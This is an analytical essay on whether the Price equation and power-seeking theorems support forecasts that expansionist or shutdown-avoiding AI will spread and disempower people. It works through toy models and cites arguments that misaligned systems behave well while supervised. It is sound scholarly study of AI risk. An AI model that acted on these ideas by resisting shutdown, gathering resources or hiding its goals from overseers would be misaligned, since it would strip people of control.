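# The Price equation and replicator dynamics as formal grounds for selection arguments about AI

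## What is a selection argument about AI, and what would make it a theorem?

A selection argument about AI holds that a trait will spread among AI systems because systems with it persist or multiply faster than those without it. The trait is usually expansion, meaning a tendency to gather computing power, money or users and use them to grow further. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, traces the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world.

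Since Butler's time, biologists have put natural selection into equations. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts, one from unequal reproduction and one from offspring that differ from their parents. The replicator equation describes how fast a type's share of the population rises or falls. Fisher's fundamental theorem, from 1930, links the rise in average fitness to the variation in fitness. The Price equation has no term for genes or organisms, so anyone can apply it to software. Hendrycks (2023) relies on this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, writing that the equation formally justifies each of the conditions under which natural selection operates. How much this supports the argument depends on what kind of theorem the Price equation is, because "theorem" can refer to several quite different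 things.

### The argument in plain words

The argument assumes that AI systems differ in how hard they pursue resources, that their successors mostly inherit these differences, and that systems that pursue resources harder grow faster. If all three conditions hold, those faster-growing systems make up a larger share of the total after one period. If the conditions continue to hold and successors copy the trait faithfully enough, these systems eventually make up nearly all of the total.

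A selection argument does not require anyone to reason about power. For example, two firms might sell automated trading agents, with one firm's software set to spend a tenth of its profits on renting servers for more copies of itself and the other's set to spend half. Neither program contains any model of power or of its rivals. If both earn the same return, then after some years most of the trading agents in operation will be copies of the program that spends half. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that systems whose behaviour supports replication can become more common without any intention to reproduce. Hendrycks gives a biological example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that cannot plan but drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

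Human choices can also select among AI systems. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. Operators will tend to leave the entangled one running, whatever its designers intended.

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, described an extreme case, a "locust-like" value system that aims only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy's resources gets a coloniser to the next galaxy one per cent sooner. A locust would burn them, and so expand faster than a coloniser that had any other use for the galaxy. Carlsmith says it is an open empirical question whether space colonisation works like this, but the example shows how anything a lineage devotes to ends other than growth can put it at a disadvantage in a contest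 over growth.

### How it differs from the argument about a single agent

An older and better-known argument reaches a similar conclusion by considering a single agent. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any capable goal-directed system will protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers build it otherwise. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and almost none can be reached by a system that has been switched off, so a system that plans well will try to gather resources and keep itself running. This is usually called instrumental convergence, and later power-seeking theorems formalize versions of it under stated conditions.

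Boudry and Friederich rightly treat instrumental convergence and selection as separate lines of reasoning, because they fail in different circumstances. Instrumental convergence requires a planner but no population, so it could apply even if only one AI existed. Evidence that AI systems make no long-range plans would weaken Omohundro's argument, but it would not affect the selection argument about the trading agents, which requires only a population. Selection cannot act on a single system with no rivals, copies or successors, however well it plans.

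The two arguments can even conflict. If nearly every goal led capable systems to accumulate resources at the same rate, lineages would not differ in that respect, and selection would have no differences to act on. Carlsmith discusses a version of this as the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under that assumption, a utilitarian and a machine that wants only paperclips could behave identically while they compete, and differ only in how they later use the resources they have won. Expansionist values outcompete others only where the assumption fails, as it does with the locusts.

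The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth, is a clean example of a selection result. In environments where its assumptions apply, the bettors who follow it will hold the money later. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, observes in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* that the criterion gives no philosophical reason to want to maximise expected log wealth.

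### Lineage, trait, fitness, variance, covariance

A lineage is an AI system together with its copies and successors, such as a model family from its first release to every copy of the latest version now running. Authors draw the boundary differently. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, counts everything that descends from a given program. Lo and Zhao group together systems that share a heritable policy, which would exclude a successor that behaves differently. Defining a lineage by descent includes such successors, so a lineage can change its character over time.

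The size of a lineage also needs a unit. Counting programs would give a tiny model the same weight as an enormous one. Lo and Zhao instead count compute (computing capacity). They define an individual as a fixed quantity of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large deployed model counts as many individuals.

A trait is any measurable property of a lineage, such as the share of its resources that it reinvests in growth. Fitness is the factor by which a lineage's size or resources grow in one period, so a lineage that goes from 200 servers to 260 has a fitness of 1.3. High fitness does not imply merit. Lineages with above-average fitness gain share in that period by definition, but the claim that a particular trait, such as heavy reinvestment, raises fitness could be false.

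Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread. For each lineage one takes the distance from the population average, squares it, and averages the squares, giving each lineage a weight equal to its share. Write *x* for a lineage's share, *z* for its trait and *w* for its fitness, with a bar for the population average and Σ for a sum over all lineages. Then

Var(*z*) = Σ *x*(*z* − *z̄*)²

If two lineages of equal size reinvest 20 and 40 per cent, the average is 30 per cent. Each differs from the average by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01.

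Covariance measures whether two quantities go together. In place of a squared distance one multiplies the lineage's distance from the average trait by its distance from the average fitness:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = Σ *x*(*w* − *w̄*)(*z* − *z̄*)

Suppose the lineage that reinvests 20 per cent grows by a factor of 1.1 and the one that reinvests 40 per cent grows by a factor of 1.5. The first is 0.1 below the average reinvestment rate of 0.3 and 0.2 below the average fitness of 1.3. The second is above both averages by the same amounts, so the covariance between reinvestment and fitness is +0.02. If the growth factors were swapped, it would be −0.02. A positive covariance means that the lineage that reinvested more grew faster, but does not establish that reinvestment was the cause.

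### Three things that people call theorems

An identity is an equation that is true by definition of its terms. For example, the closing balance on a bank statement equals the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals. This holds for every account, and nobody can forecast a balance from it. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, treat the Price equation as an identity. The equation's right-hand side redescribes the change on its left-hand side, and a biologist cannot calculate that side before observing the change. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, still calls it the most fundamental theorem of evolution, partly for its simplicity. An identity can be a theorem because it is provable, and it can be very useful for sorting out what happened. But the Price equation would hold equally in a world where expansionist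 AI lineages dwindled, so it cannot by itself be a reason to expect them to spread.

A conditional result derives a conclusion from assumptions that could be false. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in the textbook chapter *What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, gives as an example the population geneticist R. A. Fisher's argument about the ratio of males to females. Suppose a generation has *m* males and *f* females, who will together produce *N* offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has *N*/*m* offspring and the average female has *N*/*f*. When males are scarce, *N*/*m* is larger than *N*/*f*, so parents who bear sons have more grandchildren. If the tendency to bear sons is heritable, it spreads until there are equal numbers of males and females and the advantage is gone.

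Sober concludes that Fisher's sex-ratio model is mathematically correct but may apply to millions of cases or to none. Its assumptions include random mating. Where brothers mate only with their sisters, a mother has the most grandchildren by producing mainly daughters, so the even sex ratio disappears, although Fisher's reasoning is still valid. Harris has proved conditional results about AI. In a model of programs that design their own successors, a trait's share of the population approaches 100 per cent if the programs that have it have a higher long-run compound growth rate than the rest.

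The remaining kind is the process law, which Sober (1997) describes in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology* as a general statement of how systems of a specified type develop through time. Given the current state of such a system, one can use the law to calculate the probabilities of its states a fixed time later, whatever the starting date. Newton's laws do this for particles. "Bachelors are unmarried" is not a process law because it doesn't describe how a system develops. Being true by definition would not disqualify it, since Sober thinks a process law can be a mathematical truth and gives Fisher's fundamental theorem, suitably spelled out, as an example. On that view, a law can be both certain and predictive, though it remains uncertain whether any actual population is of the type it covers.

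A single piece of mathematics can therefore be both a conditional result and a process law. Fisher's sex-ratio argument, as described above, shows where the population settles but not how long it takes to get there. A process law gives the path and its speed. Speed matters a good deal for AI, because a takeover that takes ten periods is a different problem from one that takes ten thousand. To forecast expansion, a selection argument needs at least a conditional result about where the population ends up, and preferably a law for how it gets there.

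### What a proof can carry

A valid proof makes its conclusion at least as probable as its premises are together. If someone gives each of the selection argument's three conditions an 80 per cent chance of holding, and regards them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Given a valid proof from those conditions, this person should be at least 51 per cent confident that expansionists will spread, but would need reasons beyond the proof to be more confident than that.

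Disputes about AI and selection are mostly about premises. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that natural selection breeds a drive to take resources and shut out rivals, but concludes that AI will have no such drive because people select AI systems for being useful. It argues that this kind of selection will probably produce systems that flatter their users. Hendrycks starts from the same evolutionary reasoning but expects selfish systems to win, because he thinks commercial and military competition will often reward deception and the pursuit of power. The two sides disagree about which traits raise fitness, and no derivation can settle that. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way, but doubt that a market in which people choose the systems amounts to such a competition.

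Biologists have been in this position with sexual reproduction. According to Sober, they have many mathematically correct models in which it is an advantage and many in which it is a handicap, but they still do not know why it is so common.

### A population of three lineages

A small invented population puts numbers on the terms. Three AI lineages, A, B and C, hold all the compute there is.

| Lineage | Share of all compute (*x*) | Trait: share reinvested per period (*z*) | Fitness: growth factor per period (*w*) |
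|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 1.1 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1.3 |
| C | 20% | 50% | 1.5 |

The growth factor is one plus the fraction of resources reinvested. A lineage that reinvests 10 per cent has 10 per cent more compute a period later, assuming for simplicity that every unit reinvested buys one new unit and that old hardware never wears out. The rest goes to the lineage's other activities, such as work for its users. All three lineages gain compute, including A, so they compete only over their shares of the total. The largest lineage at the start is also the least expansionist. The table does not show whether a successor of C would go on reinvesting half, or whether C could still grow by a factor of 1.5 once it had become the largest of the three.

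## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Omohundro argued informally for instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of his case in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to collect numerical rewards. Most later power-seeking theorems build on theirs. Their result is narrower than the claim that capable AI will seek power, as they acknowledge in their conclusion.

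### States, rewards and power

A Markov decision process is a simple model of an agent in an environment. It has a list of possible states, a list of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a choice of action for every state, and an optimal policy gives the agent at least as much reward over time as any other. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*.

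Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. In Pac-Man, for example, they keep the maze and the ghosts but discard the usual score, and ask how best to play under other ways of rewarding the game's states.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write *V*\*(*s*) for the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state *s* onwards under reward function *R*. The power of *s* is, roughly, the average of this quantity over many reward functions:

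POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. The definition does not include other agents.

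### One end state against three

Suppose an agent can go left to an end state called Off, which represents shutdown, or right to a junction where it can choose among three other end states, A, B and C. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there. The agent cares only about its average reward over the long run (γ = 1), so the rewards at the start and the junction, which it visits only once, don't affect its choice. It goes to whichever end state has the highest reward.

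A reward function that gives 10 for Off and 5, 3 and 0 for the other end states favours going left. Swapping Off's reward with that of any other end state makes going right the better choice.

| Reward function | Off | A | B | C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Left |
| Off and A swapped | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Right |
| Off and B swapped | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
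| Off and C swapped | 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 | Right |

Every reward function that favours Off therefore yields three that favour going right. None of these is counted twice, because different swaps put the 10 in different places and undoing a swap recovers the original. Of the 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the end states, six put the 10 on Off and 18 put it somewhere on the right.

The junction also has more power than Off in this example. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

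The general theorem concerns any fork whose two sides share no long-run outcomes, and where the outcomes on one side include a relabelled copy of those on the other. Take any probability distribution *D* over reward functions, including one that puts all its weight on a single reward function. Shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, and call the resulting set of distributions the orbit of *D*. Writing P for the probability that a move is optimal, with right as the larger side, Turner and colleagues prove that for every *D*

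number of orbit members with P(right) > P(left) ≥ number of orbit members with P(right) < P(left)

In the paper, "most reward functions" means that in every orbit, at least half of the members that favor one side favor the larger side, so an even split also counts. If the larger side also has an extra outcome that could be uniquely best, then in some orbits a strict majority of those members favor it. Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally, however likely anyone is to build an agent with those rewards. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be likelier than others in practice.

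The discount rate matters too. With γ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and compares a single state, Off, with another single state, the junction, so the shuffles split evenly. Turner and colleagues' second result covers every discount rate, but it requires a closer match between the two sides than many environments have.

Since a shutdown state leads only to itself, the long-run theorem implies that average-reward maximisers tend to avoid it wherever there are other states to settle in. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into the ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while moving away keeps thousands of outcomes possible.

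### More power, less often optimal

Optimal agents do not always go where power is greatest. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix, with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1. Going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and going north with probability 1/3, even though north leads to the state with more power (3/4, compared with 2/3).

Those power values are the average of the best of three draws and the average of the best of two. Going north leaves the agent able to reach every long-run outcome it could reach by going north-east, plus one more. Going north is better only when that extra outcome is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the agent can reach the best outcome more directly by going north-east, even though that state has less power. Power averages how well an agent could do, whereas the chance of being optimal depends only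 on how often an action is the best choice. The counterexample doesn't contradict the fork theorem, which requires the two sides to have no outcomes in common.

In the doctoral thesis that contains these theorems, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) nevertheless drew on them to predict that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That forecast needed much more support than the theorems provide.

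### Agents that are not optimal, and agents that have been trained

No real system follows an optimal policy in a complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument requires only a decision procedure whose choice changes when someone shuffles its inputs, not an optimal policy.

A procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every input that makes it favour the first set has *n* shuffled versions that make it favour the second, with no version counted twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every orbit then contains at least *n* times as many inputs favouring the second set as the first. In the example above, *n* is 3. The procedure doesn't need to be intelligent. One of theirs reads a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1.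 A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game with very sparse rewards. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so placing a reward elsewhere can't get it to leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, could pursue a reward almost anywhere in the level. They speculate that stronger algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since an algorithm is more useful if people can aim it at many tasks. If so, the tendency would strengthen as AI improves.

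Developers, however, get whatever goal training produces rather than picking one by shuffling rewards. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for this. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set.

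The agent now faces a new situation, from which it can reach no state it saw in training, and must choose between shutting down and carrying on. Training did not constrain the rewards of the states ahead, so a goal with those rewards shuffled is still in the set. For example, if shutdown gives a reward of 10 once, and another state gives 2 per visit and can be revisited often enough to count as four visits after discounting, shutdown is better by 10 to 8. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on is better by 40 to 2. If *n* reachable states allow such a swap, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent for nine states.

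Krakovna and Kramar turn that fraction into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the set. They list both as simplifying assumptions, along with a finite environment, non-negative rewards, a high discount rate and a complete separation between old states and new ones.

### Power as a choice of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses ordinary decision theory instead of reinforcement learning. Its agent moves through a finite decision tree to a final outcome and maximises expected utility. Each option gives the agent access to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and the agent has more power when that set is larger. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no pattern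 of utilities and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent to everything.

"Larger" can mean several things, and the strength of the result depends on which.

| The more powerful option offers | A random agent choosing between the two |
|---|---|
| All the other option's lotteries, plus more | Is more likely than not to take it |
| All of them, with room to spare in every direction | Takes it with probability 1 |
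| A relabelled copy of them, plus more | Is at least as likely to take it as not |
| A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Is more likely than not to take it |

Survival usually fits the first or second row, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. An agent facing a choice in the second row will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to gain more power.

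But most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, so neither set of lotteries need contain the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can solve this problem. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and face equal odds of the other three. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the others gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option a random agent is likelier to take depends on which sort of agent is more common, and treating outcomes symmetrically does not determine that.

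The problem is smaller when more power is available. The ability to bring about any outcome with near-certainty is attractive under almost any goal, so Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for an AI with a real chance at near-absolute power. It may predict rather little in a world with many agents where none can hope for that much power.

### Is there a goal to shuffle?

Retargetability addresses the objection that real agents are not optimal, but it does not show that a trained network pursues a goal. Turner came to doubt the link between reward and goal in 2022, and Turner and Tadepalli report in a footnote his argument that capable training algorithms do not necessarily produce networks best understood as optimising the reward. Reward changes a network during training, but this does not settle what the network will do in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar cite the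 same argument and respond by assuming that a goal forms. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, but doubts the usual arguments that sufficiently optimised agents must behave like one.

An agent might also dislike seeking power as such. Tarsney accepts that this possibility would rule out certainty about what any agent will do. But he suspects that the weaker results would still hold, because someone with no information about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

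### How likely is each goal?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that agents act on the goals they have, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffled versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. The same could be true of an AI that is decent at learning values and is trained in reasonably good conditions.

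The best available reply, from Krakovna and Kramar, is that training cannot directly constrain goals in situations it never covered. But their own example counts against treating goals in those situations as random draws. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ran to the end of the level because it had carried over the wrong regularity from training.

Training might also make power-seeking more likely than a random draw would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and that the resulting high reward would reinforce those goals. Thorstad expects training to have the opposite effect. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.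 A chat answer is weak evidence about what an agent with the means to act would do, but both arguments are about training, and the answer has to come from there. Selection arguments need no probability distribution over goals, though whether they therefore avoid the other objections is a separate question.

### Who divides up the environment?

The result of counting states depends on how the modeller defines them. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example above, dividing Off into five such states would give the left side the top reward in five of every eight shuffles. If agents would choose Dreamland, developers have an easy way to prevent shutdown avoidance. If agents would instead recognise that the five states are much the same, the number of states was a poor guide to what they would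 choose in the first place.

The second alternative seems much more plausible. A defender could reply that a machine can make far more differences that a goal might track when it is running than when it is off. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what goals are like, and the theorems were supposed to work without such a claim.

The result also depends on what gets shuffled. Suppose that four of the five opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge led to death. Most agents would survive if rewards were shuffled over final outcomes, because survival leads to more outcomes than death does, but most would die if rewards were shuffled over the opening moves.

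In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow lets the agent care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. He draws the agent's desires at random, so that each way the world could go is equally desirable on average, and how desirable one is doesn't depend on the others. In any one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. But in decisions with more options or more steps, Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the second, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

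The bias towards later choices can make an agent more likely to risk its survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Most of its plans begin with a round of roulette, so with random desires it will probably play.

### From keeping options to disempowering people

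An agent that reliably keeps its options open need not harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they leave open when seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger premise that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this premise Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. As a comparison, he notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices, since other deliberating agents tend to create decisions for it to make.

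Tarsney agrees that power in his sense need not be scarce. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks this plausibly changes once agents want different things and refuse to defer, because an agent can then get its way only if the others cannot stop it. So Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that power-seeking leads to catastrophe, but the missing step is not far-fetched for an AI whose aims conflict with ours and which could realistically win. Whether any AI will be in that position depends on its alignment and capability, which none of these models represents.

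### The premises that carry the weight

A forecast that some actual AI system will take power from people needs all of the following, and the theorems assume or omit each of them:

1. The system acts on goals about outcomes, or at least someone could redirect it from one outcome to another by changing what it is rewarded for.
2. Training does not concentrate its goals on the outcomes that leave people in control.
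3. The states in the model correspond to differences that its goals would track.
4. The option that gains power gives up little that the system wants, so that the choice resembles a fork with a larger copy on one side and not a trade-off or a detour.
5. Keeping its options open requires taking control away from people, and its other goals do not hold it back.

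## What does the Price equation say, and does it predict anything?

The Price equation does not involve an agent's goals, unlike the power-seeking theorems. George Price had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project, a science journalist and a computer developer at IBM before he took up evolutionary theory in London (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*).

Deriving the Price equation takes a few lines of algebra and uses no facts about the world. This makes the equation very general, and it is also why biologists have argued for twenty years about whether it is useful.

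### From a weighted mean to the equation

A population's average trait is a weighted mean, in which each lineage counts in proportion to its share:

*z̄* = Σ *xz*

Over one period a lineage grows by the factor *w*, while the population as a whole grows by the average factor *w̄*. The lineage's new share is therefore

*x*′ = *xw*/*w̄*

Its successors may also differ from their predecessors. Write Δ*z* for that difference, so that the successors have the trait *z* + Δ*z*. The new average is

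*z̄*′ = Σ *x*′(*z* + Δ*z*)

The new share is based on descent, whether or not the successors resemble their predecessors, as Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Any change in the successors' behaviour therefore goes into Δ*z*.

Now put *xw*/*w̄* in place of *x*′, subtract the old average from both sides, and multiply by *w̄*. With Δ*z̄* for the change in the average, this gives

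*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Σ *xwz* − *w̄z̄* + Σ *xw*Δ*z*

The first two terms on the right are the covariance of fitness and trait. Multiplying out its definition, Σ *x*(*w* − *w̄*)(*z* − *z̄*), gives Σ *xwz* − *w̄z̄* − *w̄z̄* + *w̄z̄*, and the last two pieces cancel. Writing E for an average over lineages, weighted by their shares, and dividing by *w̄* again, one arrives at the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

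The first part is the selection term. The second is called the transmission term, though it covers every source of change other than unequal growth. Frank's examples include lightning strikes and new food sources. For AI lineages, the term would include fine-tuning, a new owner or a change in the law.

### The three lineages again

In the invented population of A, B and C, the average trait (the fraction a lineage reinvests), weighted by share of compute, is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.24. Mean fitness is 1.24.

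| Lineage | Share | Trait minus mean | Fitness minus mean | Share × both differences | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.0098 | 0.444 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.06 | +0.06 | 0.0011 | 0.315 |
| C | 0.2 | +0.26 | +0.26 | 0.0135 | 0.242 |

The fifth column adds up to a covariance of 0.0244. Dividing by 1.24 gives a selection term of +0.0197. If successors copy their predecessors exactly, the transmission term is zero and average reinvestment rises from 24 per cent to just under 26 per cent.

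Now suppose that at the end of the period developers retrain every successor to reinvest two percentage points less. A's successors reinvest 8 per cent, B's 28 and C's 48. The transmission term is −0.02, and the total change is 0.0197 − 0.02, or about zero.

The average did not change, although C's share of all compute rose from 20 to 24 per cent. The equation's most practical use is to reveal such changes by separating the two terms. This matters here because the terms balance only temporarily. If growth still equals one plus the fraction reinvested, and developers make the same cut again, the selection term is 0.0208 in the second period and the average starts to rise slowly.

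The derivation took for granted that everything in the later population descends from something in the earlier one. A company that trains a new model from scratch breaks that rule. Frank gives a simplified form of an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, in which a fraction *p* of the later population has no ancestors and has an average trait *z*\*:

Δ*z̄* = (1 − *p*) × (selection term + transmission term) + *p*(*z*\* − *z̄*)

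If newcomers that reinvest 5 per cent end the period with a tenth of all compute, and the older lineages copy faithfully, average reinvestment changes by 0.9 × 0.0197 + 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.24) = −0.0013. The newcomers lower the average by slightly more than selection among the older lineages raises it.

### Why nobody can run it forward

Applying the equation to the second period requires that period's growth factors and trait changes, which the first period's equation does not contain. A new tax on large data centres might reverse the growth factors, so that A now grows by 1.5 and C by 1.1. With faithful copying in both periods, the selection term in the second is then −0.0192, and the equation still holds exactly.

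Fixing the growth rule removes this problem but leaves another. Suppose every lineage always grows by a factor of one plus the fraction it reinvests, and successors copy perfectly. Compare A, B and C with a second population of two equal-sized lineages, one reinvesting 0.0838 and the other 0.3962.

| | Three lineages | Two lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trait at the start | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Variance at the start | 0.0244 | 0.0244 |
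| First change in the average | +0.0197 | +0.0197 |
| Second change in the average | +0.0205 | +0.0191 |
| Average in the long run | 0.5 | 0.396 |

The two populations have the same average, variance and first change, so those figures are not enough to distinguish them. But in one population the typical unit of compute ends up in a lineage that reinvests half its resources, while in the other that share never exceeds 40 per cent. The outcomes differ because selection can only favour lineages that already exist, and the second population has none as expansionist as C.

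The two part ways because their variances do. Under this growth rule fitness is just the trait plus one, so the covariance of fitness and trait equals the variance of the trait. The second change therefore depends on the new variance. Frank notes that the "trait" in the Price equation can be any measurement, including a squared distance from the mean. Applying the equation to those squared distances gives

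new variance = old variance + *m*/*w̄* − (Δ*z̄*)²

where *m* is the average cubed distance from the mean, a measure of how lopsided the population is. In the three-lineage population *m* is 0.0022, because C lies so far above the rest, and the variance grows to 0.0258. The two-lineage population is symmetrical, so *m* is zero and the variance shrinks to 0.0240. Predicting the third change would require the new value of *m*, which depends on the average fourth power, and so on up. In general the chain of averages does not stop until one knows the whole distribution.

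### What makes a forecast possible

Biologists call a model dynamically sufficient if its present state determines its later states, or their probabilities if the model includes chance. Frank credits the term to a 1974 work by the geneticist Richard Lewontin.

The Price equation needs several additions before it can be used to forecast. A forecaster must know the share and trait of every lineage, or assume a shape for the distribution, such as a bell curve, that a few numbers describe completely and that selection preserves. The forecaster also needs a rule that gives each lineage's growth factor from the present state of the population, including any effect of how common its rivals are. A second rule must cover how successors differ from predecessors, and a third must cover newcomers, even if it is only that there are none.

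The two invented populations meet all these requirements once we have the full list of lineages. A lineage's size after *t* periods is its starting size times (1 + *z*)^*t*, and after ten periods the averages are 0.421 and 0.373. These forecasts come entirely from the added rules, and writing the same rules in another notation, such as the replicator equation, would give the same numbers.

Animal breeders have worked this way for a long time. Their standard formula is

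*R* = *Sh*²

Here *S* is the gap between the average trait value of the animals chosen for breeding, weighted by their contributions to the next generation, and the average for the whole herd. *R* is the resulting change in the offspring's average, and *h*² is heritability, the fraction of the gap that the offspring inherit. For the three AI lineages, *S* is 0.0197. If training pulls every successor halfway back towards the starting average, *h*² is 0.5 and the formula gives a rise of 0.0098.

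Okasha and Otsuka observe that the breeder's formula is almost always false as a description of what happened in an actual herd, because real animals never match its assumptions exactly. The Price equation is always true, but a breeder can use the breeder's formula to predict the response to selection before choosing the animals. The prediction works as long as whatever produced last generation's response stays the same in the next, which past data cannot guarantee. This condition is demanding for AI, because developers can change how successors inherit their traits whenever they change the training method.

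### The dispute over tautology

In August 1973, Price told W. D. Hamilton, the biologist who had first used the equation, that he now thought the equation less useful than he once had. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, his reason was that it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population.

The economist Matthijs van Veelen made a related criticism in 2005 and has since restated it in the replies to reviewers published with *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. He argued that Price's 1970 paper conflated deriving predictions from a model with drawing conclusions from data, and that the equation as biologists used it helped with neither. He also objected to the statistical vocabulary, because in probability theory a covariance is a property of a random variable, whereas the quantity in the Price equation summarises one particular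 change from parents to offspring.

Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) made the best-known jibe in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*. They compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but no help. In a 2011 book, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield took up their charge that the equation is a tautology, writing that answers seem to pop out of it like rabbits from a magician's hat. In *The problem with the Price equation*, van Veelen (2020) argued more carefully that the terms lose their meaning without assumptions about how fitness depends on the trait.

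Frank agreed that the equation is a tautology but did not see this as a flaw, because much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a different form, and some forms make connections easier to see. He had called it a mathematical tautology in 1995, and wrote then that it could solve no problem that other methods could not. He also argued that dynamic sufficiency is a property of the assumptions one brings to a problem. Van Veelen and his colleagues had made nearly the same point in the paper criticising him, and Frank was plainly annoyed to find it presented as a disagreement.

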